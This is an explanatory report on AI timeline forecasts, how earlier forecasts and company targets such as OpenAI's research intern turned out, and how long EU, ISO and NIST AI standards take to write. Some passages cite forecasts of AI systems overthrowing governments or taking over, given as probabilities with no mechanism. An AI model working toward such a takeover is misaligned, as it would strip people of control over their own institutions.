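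In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have guessed that this would take most of a decade. The forecast changed mainly because AI solved hundreds of well-defined mathematics problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas. Patel thinks AI research will reward these abilities even more, because companies care whether a method works and do not need a new theory to explain it.

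Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, without being able to do either. This is a good answer for well-defined problems but less convincing for the rest of AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof with little compute, while a full-scale test of a new training method can take weeks on thousands of chips.

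A few days later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a lower number because AI could have the power to take over without doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a third figure, a 50% chance of a disastrous end, with no one-year deadline, if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

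*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other things that people mean by a timeline, including the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at slightly below 50%. The table lists these milestones separately and adds two forecasts from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil.

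| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median around early 2031 |
| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor without people | 30% by end of 2027, at least 60% by end of 2028 |
| Patel | November 13, 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030, with no stated probability |
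| Christiano | November 16, 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% in the next year |
| Mowshowitz | November 18, 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 27, 2026 | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
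| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |

Only the last two rows give probabilities for the same event by the same date. Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% both cover the period to the end of 2028, but they are compatible because AI could take over its own development by then and still be worse than human experts at many other things.

### Who answers, and what they have to gain

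About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, each for $50 or the equivalent. The share of people in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and highly cited researchers were also less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias in the results, but a survey with few people from industry includes few who had used unreleased models. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

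Such surveys may be biased towards people who already care strongly about the future of AI. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach this level, which makes that bias less likely but also means that most gave a fairly quick opinion on a subject outside their own research.

Field and colleagues looked for people with varied views, but interviewed only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The proportions in the study are therefore poor estimates for the profession as a whole.

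The interviews suggest that a forecaster's surroundings influence what they are willing to say. One academic feared seeming like a crackpot for discussing an intelligence explosion. Managers at the leading companies encouraged such discussions, and sceptical interviewees noted that the companies had to impress investors. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. Clark's position at Anthropic is therefore a reason for caution, but company staff also see new models months before outsiders, so discounting everything they say would exclude some of the best-informed opinions.

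Long-range surveys also offer panellists almost no reward for accuracy, since someone who answers 2050 will wait decades to find out whether they were right. Questions that resolve within a year or two are a better test, and LEAP includes many of them.

### Old evidence and shared evidence

Forecasts on some of those short-range questions can go out of date quickly. In the spring 2026 round, experts expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

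In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast in late 2025 that the best AI would solve 33% of a collection of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a single set of only 15 problems.

The panel's forecast of 2050 also predates the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it is weak evidence that experts reject the 2027 dates other forecasters gave in November. But the panel would not necessarily agree with those dates now. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and about three quarters of the panellists who answered both times changed their forecast by no more than one point.

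Forecasters outside the leading AI companies may become even less informed about the most capable models. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. If the first group is right, academics who answer surveys will increasingly base their forecasts on models that the leading companies have already replaced.

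The forecasts from November 2026 are recent, but many of them rely on the same evidence. Patel's essay begins its argument with METR's assessment, which also prompted the AI Futures Project to move its dates for a SAR to 2027. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay. Häggström (2026) was already expecting faster progress, and *Timelines are getting crazy short* describes Christiano's interview as a further push in that direction. It is reasonable to learn from a well-informed person, but treating Christiano's and Häggström's forecasts as separate counts some of the same evidence twice.

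Other sources reuse METR's time horizons in the same way. One company researcher told Field and colleagues about planning around METR's four-month doubling time, and Clark's essay uses METR's chart and Cotra's prediction for the end of the year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had guidance from more than 100 experts for the *International AI Safety Report*, which found it plausible that progress up to 2030 could stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. For more specific scenarios and forecasts, the report also drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, among others, so it is not fully independent of that institute's surveys.

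However, people with the same evidence can disagree. Erdil gave the 20% forecast about three weeks after METR published its assessment, and still has a median of 2040 for full automation. In the discussion, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan.

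## How earlier forecasts and company targets turned out

Nobody can score Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts until the end of 2028, but the target dates of many older forecasts have already passed. Forecasts about mathematics are the easiest to check because medals, test scores and proofs leave little doubt about whether the predicted event happened.

### Mathematical milestones

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), no AI could earn a point at the IMO in 2023, and Google DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point in 2024.

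Few people had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad so soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 2022 predictions by 169 experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Early in 2022, Paul Christiano publicly put the chance below 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, put it above 16%.

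A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve. But the tournament's forecasters also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

Forecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier contest. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had them predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7% by June 2022 and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. One of Steinhardt's students, who had forecast a score of 30% for July 2025, announced OpenAI's gold medal that month.

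By early 2025, forecasters were much closer. The median forecast was April 2026 for Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) and December 2025 for a Metaculus question about publicly available language models. July's models were neither open-source nor publicly available, so they did not strictly meet either question's condition.

The date of the medal also depended on luck. One more point would have brought it forward by a year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both companies' models solved the same five problems, none of them harder than problems AI could already solve, and failed on the sixth, which was much harder. With a slightly less favorable set of problems, gold might not have come until 2026.

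Forecasters then overestimated progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many fields. The best score was 8% in early 2025, when *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, called a score above 50% by the end of the year plausible. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) was 64.6% in August and 50.1% by November. But Good Judgment Open (2026) recorded a top score of only 38.3% on the test makers' dashboard on February 2, 2026. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model could use tools, which usually help, so they may account for some of the rise since February.

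Forecasters were most wrong about research mathematics. Just after the gold medals, the mathematician Daniel Litt considered whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Sixteen months later, a proof produced with AI settled the hypothesis. Litt had given no date and allowed that AI might overcome the obstacles soon, so his reading of the medals was reasonable at the time.

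*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed machine learning researchers, and the median respondent gave AI a 40% chance of proving mathematical theorems within 50 years, which puts a 50% chance after 2070. Only 15 people answered that question, and surveys of this kind usually require the AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them. By 2026 AI was solving hundreds of open problems, but people had posed most of them.

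| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves theorems: even odds after about 2070 | Hundreds of results in 2026 | More than 40 years too slow, if problems posed by people count |
| MATH: 12.7% by June 2022 | About 50% | About three years too slow |
| Open-source AI wins IMO gold: April 2026 | July 2025, by closed models | Nine months too slow, if closed models count |
| Public language model reaches IMO gold: December 2025 | July 2025, by unreleased models | Four months too slow, if unreleased models count |
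| Humanity's Last Exam: 64.6% by the end of 2025 | 38.3% in February 2026, 74.2% with tools in November | Between one and eleven months too fast |

The errors shrank mainly because the later forecasts covered shorter periods. A prediction of a benchmark score five months ahead is likely to miss by less than one made years ahead.

A high score on Humanity's Last Exam demonstrates expert-level performance on closed questions but does not by itself suggest that AI can do research, as the benchmark's makers wrote in advance. Forecasts about research and coding therefore need to be assessed separately.

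### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The report converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1x means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5x means that they moved half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66x the pace of the published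 curve, because that curve contained an error.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%, because they thought computing power deserved less weight.

The scenario's takeoff, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, lasts all of 2027, so it begins 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and takeoff begins at the end of 2027. The authors also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, which moved their estimate of the start to mid-2028.

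In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of this rise may be because it had stopped grading expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slow. At a pace of 75%, the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027.

The scenario was less accurate on politics and public opinion. In it, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had not happened. The authors had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 they estimated the lead at no more than two months. Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on their chosen survey measure.

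A good score on these predictions would only modestly support the rest of the scenario. The authors wrote their predictions for 2025 after a quarter of the year had passed, and the most consequential events they describe take place in 2027. But the scenario was faster than their own median forecasts, so a pace below 1x does not mean that those forecasts were too early.

### Medians that moved in both directions

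While events ran behind the scenario in 2025, the group's forecasts moved later. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. At the end of the year his median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was early 2032. Much of this change came from the group's new mathematical model. By April 2026 Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2030. Kokotajlo's had moved earlier by about a year and a half, and so had both forecasters' medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

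The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. Newly tested models had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough to cut the 80% horizon required for an AC from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, models reach the lower target about six months sooner, so changing the target accounts for roughly a third of Kokotajlo's shift. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies, some of whom still expected automated research even sooner.

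The medians moved slightly earlier again in August, and the much larger revision came in November. Over a year and a half, Lifland's median moved about two years later and then back again. The differences between consecutive updates are not precise.

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, but withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, on March 5, as much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 was already about halfway there. Of METR's 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of it.

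The new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's argument was partly that long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month's work often divides into pieces of a few days. If agents can reliably finish the pieces and keep good enough records to join them up, they might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra thought this would probably not work fully, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

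The corrected March forecast now looks too high. If the best horizon was about 40 hours in November and doubles every 3.6 months, it passed 24 hours around the end of August and will reach 100 hours in about April 2027. That would make the January forecast of 24 hours four months too slow and the March forecast of 100 hours three months too fast. Both errors are approximate because METR had to change its tasks to measure horizons this long, as Cotra had expected.

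### What the companies promised

OpenAI has set the most specific targets. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI later specified March 2028 for the automated researcher.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had its research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

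The 3.1 figure measures running time. For each eight-hour day a researcher works, agents run for about 25 hours in total, for example six agents for a little over four hours each. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that spends a day on a successful idea.

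OpenAI's data on success are more relevant, though an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. The definition allows this, since an intern works under direction, but it is doubtful that a system that often needs help within a day's work can handle tasks lasting several days. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. Fortune (2026) also stressed that the company had met the goal by its own metrics. Overall, OpenAI appears to have met a loosely defined target on time.

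The March 2028 target could prove similarly flexible. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", so it could declare success with a system well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). It also says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough. In the summer it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. When it later restricted its Astra models further, the number of chips assigned to their experiments fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of that lost capacity, so the restrictions redirected the company's work more than they reduced it.

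In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any software a person uses for digital work, can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment or robots through a computer.

That period has begun, and AI meets parts of the description. It has solved mathematics problems that the best people had failed to solve for decades, and the best models have about even odds of completing software tasks that take a person a week. The rest is in doubt, because the leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee and could not yet contribute much on their own to the most important parts of Anthropic's model training. Anthropic has a few months left, and success by then looks unlikely if "most disciplines"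 is read strictly. Still, the company was far closer than the researchers who in 2023 gave machines even odds of beating people at every task by 2047.

### Which way forecasters err

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions and found early support for the popular view that AI does better on tests than forecasters expect but changes the world more slowly. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that. Across all the questions, the errors cancelled out. However, some of the measures had little to do with AI. The one for computing power mostly covered supercomputers that run scientific simulations.

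The people who made low forecasts for AI in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about clean energy, so general caution about technology does not explain their AI forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

More recent results fit the popular account less well. Epoch AI compared predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 with outcomes at the end of the year.

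| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
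| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. Their revenue forecast started from a figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling even an up-to-date figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

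These participants had mostly heard of the survey through a newsletter and posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The 2022 tournament drew on a much broader group. The benchmark forecasts may have improved partly because the survey reached people who already expected fast progress. This selection would also explain why they expected so much public alarm, since people who worry about AI may assume that others soon will.

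Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is a counterexample, because customers were paying for usefulness and even enthusiasts greatly underestimated revenue. No single correction works for all forecasts of AI's wider effects, because forecasters have underestimated what customers will pay and overestimated public attention and government action, both of which depend on people with many other concerns.

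The right correction for past bias therefore depends on whose forecasts are being corrected. Moving every date earlier would have improved the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts but worsened the 2025 forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench.

Between 2018 and 2025, the annual State of AI Report made 69 predictions, each for the following year. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. This hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because a forecaster can raise it by making safer predictions. But the misses suggest that specific predictions about AI often fail even a year ahead.

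### From short questions to long ones

So far, accuracy in predicting next year's benchmarks has not helped identify whose forecasts to trust about the next decade. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later.

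Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Erdil might both predict next year's coding scores correctly, but Erdil thinks a high score is much weaker evidence of how soon AI could replace workers. Only longer experience, not a forecasting question about benchmarks, can test that belief.

Prieto found no loss of accuracy on longer questions, but the comparison was between periods of under a year and periods of about two years, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for 2035. The 2022 tournament also gives some support to simple methods. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, and even the median of the whole group did not clearly beat it. But many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit such a formula. The formula could not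 predict an acceleration, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about AI research.

Few long-range forecasts of AI are detailed enough to grade. One is "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. That is impressive for a scenario written before ChatGPT, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, is not a neutral judge because he helped write *AI 2027*. People also remember this scenario because it did well, so a fair test would include the forgotten scenarios from 2021.

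*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2014 study which found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. It leaves open whether recent surveys follow this pattern. If they did, the predicted date would get later by about a year every year. But in surveys of AI researchers, the predicted wait for machines that beat people at every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Only the last figure is within the 15-to-25-year range, and the wait fell by 21 years in seven years, so researchers do seem to have changed their minds in response to events.

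## How long AI standards take to write

Many timelines include written rules alongside technical milestones, assuming that people will have agreed how to test and manage AI by the time it reaches a certain level. The dates for these rules are easier to check than forecasts of AI's abilities because official bodies publish when they started and finished. A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or methods, such as how to test a product or how a company should manage risks. Governments have produced some official AI guidance in less than a year, but the first standard written for the EU's AI Act took more than three years.

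### The stages of an international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to write the standards. The stages below come from Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course in standards work, and the publication time comes from ISO's planning tool.

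| Stage | What happens | Default waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | None |
| Committee draft | The committee's members comment (optional) | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies comment and vote | 8 weeks for translation, 12 for voting |
| Approval | Members vote on a final draft (skipped by default) | 8 weeks |
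| Publication | Staff prepare and issue the standard | About 16 weeks |

Under ISO rules, a draft passes the enquiry stage if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Otherwise it goes back to the committee.

Developing an AI standard takes up to 36 months on the default path and about nine on the shortest. Both periods start when members approve the project, so they exclude any time spent persuading members to begin. The nine-month path leaves almost no time for writing, because translation, voting and publication take 36 weeks, or more than eight months, even if the committee has a finished draft on the first day.

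ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how organisations should manage their development and use of AI, was published on December 18, 2023, according to IEC (2023). Japan's economy ministry, METI, dates the founding of SC 42, the committee that wrote it, to 2017, so the standard took at most about six years. It probably took much less, since the committee also wrote more basic standards during those years, such as one on terminology. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) dates the final draft to September 22, less than three months before publication. European bodies later adopted the same text, and the Slovenian edition appeared in May 2026, more than two years after the original.

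### The European request

The AI Act sets demanding but general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, but only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, has checked the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

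Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they created in June 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the official dates. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which JTC 21 also missed. The second deadline was never realistic, because none of the main drafts had gone to public enquiry, and the enquiry alone took three months for the first one that did.

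JTC 21's experts had started before the law was final. The Commission made its first request 14 months before the AI Act was published, while lawmakers were still changing the text. The experts also could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because its aim and its idea of risk differ from those of the Act, which is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

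The newsletter writer adamleonsmith adds that few European standards committees have had so many members from such varied backgrounds, which slows agreement. The writer also says the Commission wanted standards for some things nobody yet had an established way of doing.

*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures that CEN and CENELEC took in October 2025 to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, the committee could publish it without a final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

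The fast track did not help the first standard, EN 18286, which sets out the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed its enquiry in January 2026. Too few national members supported it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the experts set aside five days in March to discuss the answers still in dispute.

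The final vote on the revised draft closed on June 11, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12 and that it gained legal effect on October 14. That was 41 months after the Commission's request.

### New dates for the law

The EU postponed the obligations through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were missing. The Parliament's timeline dates the law's adoption to May 29, 2026, while EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval a month later.

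| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

In October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. The table gives the latest details for the main standards, mostly from the trade unions' February newsletter and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

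| Subject | Number | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised since October 14, 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent to the Commission for review before enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts, which were a single part in February |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 in February, since renumbered | Draft |
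| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft, due to reach the Commission by June 15, 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft, with the same June target |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |
| System logging (international) | ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry ended in February, still in development in July |

Most of the standards now look set to miss the target of being finished by the end of 2026. EN 18286 gained legal effect just under a year after its enquiry began. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by about the end of 2026 to gain legal effect before the first new deadline. A draft that passes at the first attempt should be quicker, so the later standards could still meet the deadline. Companies would then have only a few months to apply them.

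The high-risk standards do not cover the general-purpose models at the centre of most AI timelines. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first standard took another 41 months, that standard would have legal effect in June 2030.

### Faster instruments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works faster because it writes its own texts and doesn't need countries to vote for them. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, required NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks within two years. NIST asked for public comments in July 2021, published two drafts in 2022, and released the AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks late.

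NIST later added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave NIST 270 days to produce the profile, and NIST published it on time in July 2024. NIST could move quickly partly because it was extending an existing framework.

NIST's work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked for comments on how to secure them, and the following month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its risk framework took 18 months from the request for comments to the finished text. At the same pace, NIST would finish a comparable text on agents in mid-2027.

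The EU also has a quicker instrument, its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including AI companies. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 and set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for the code. The Commission published it on July 10, ten weeks late.

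The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the shortest deadline. President Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary commitments on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, four months after the signing.

| Text | Mandate | Finished | Months | What following it gives a company |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
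| EN 18286 | May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 | A presumption of complying with part of the AI Act |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2021 | January 2023 | 25 | No general legal protection |
| EU code of practice | August 2024 | July 2025 | 11 | A way to show compliance, but no presumption |
| NIST generative AI profile | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 | No general legal protection |
| Minimum standards under the White House accord | September 2026 | Due January 2027 | 4 | Fulfilment of a voluntary commitment |

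The faster texts are also less exact. For example, the code requires developers to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret that commitment, with a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarifying. Some of the work that a standards committee does before publication therefore had to be done afterwards.

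### What sets the pace

EN 18286 took less than three and a half years, which is less time than the average European standard. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the average is six years and that the Commission wants to cut it to four. EN 18286 was late mainly because the Commission had originally allowed only 23 months.

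About 29 of the 41 months passed before any public vote, between the request and the start of the enquiry. The enquiry took three months, revising the draft and voting again took four to five, and adoption took another month. The Commission's final review and the citation in the Official Journal took three more. Skipping the final vote therefore addresses only a small part of the delay.

Drafting takes a long time partly because of consensus rules. A committee tries to settle objections before it votes, because a country that still objects can vote against the draft and help send it back. Many of the experts are volunteers who do this work alongside their jobs. JTC 21's workload became so heavy that it issued advice on managing stress in March 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Adding experts would spread the work but also bring in more views to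 reconcile.

Legal requirements add to the difficulty. The Commission's checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that give the same result when repeated. Such tests are hard to write for AI because researchers have not settled how to measure many of the properties involved. For example, GPT-5 would have been below a legal limit of a three-hour time horizon on METR's original tasks and above it on the revised ones.

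The quality management standard, EN 18286, may have come first because a committee can require a company to keep records and assign responsibilities without knowing how to measure bias or robustness. If so, the remaining standards will be harder to write and will probably take longer than EN 18286 did.

### Speed and legitimacy

Until harmonised standards are ready, companies need other ways to prove that they comply, which are usually more complicated and expensive. According to the newsletter by adamleonsmith, nearly all manufacturers covered by cybersecurity rules for radio equipment had to plan for costly outside assessment until the standards were ready in 2025. For the AI Act, the delay also means people wait 12 to 16 months longer for the protections the high-risk rules were meant to give them.

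The argument for taking time is that harmonised standards have legal consequences although no parliament writes them. The EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law, so it matters who had a say in them. The law firm CMS reports that several members of JTC 21 warned that the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The voting on EN 18286 partly supports their warning, since the original draft failed and a revised one passed five months later. Under the fast track, a draft with slightly more support could have been published with its known faults.

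The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot find out whom its experts work for. The Commission replied that it does not have that information either. It pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, who described their own interests, so it does not show who has the most influence. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

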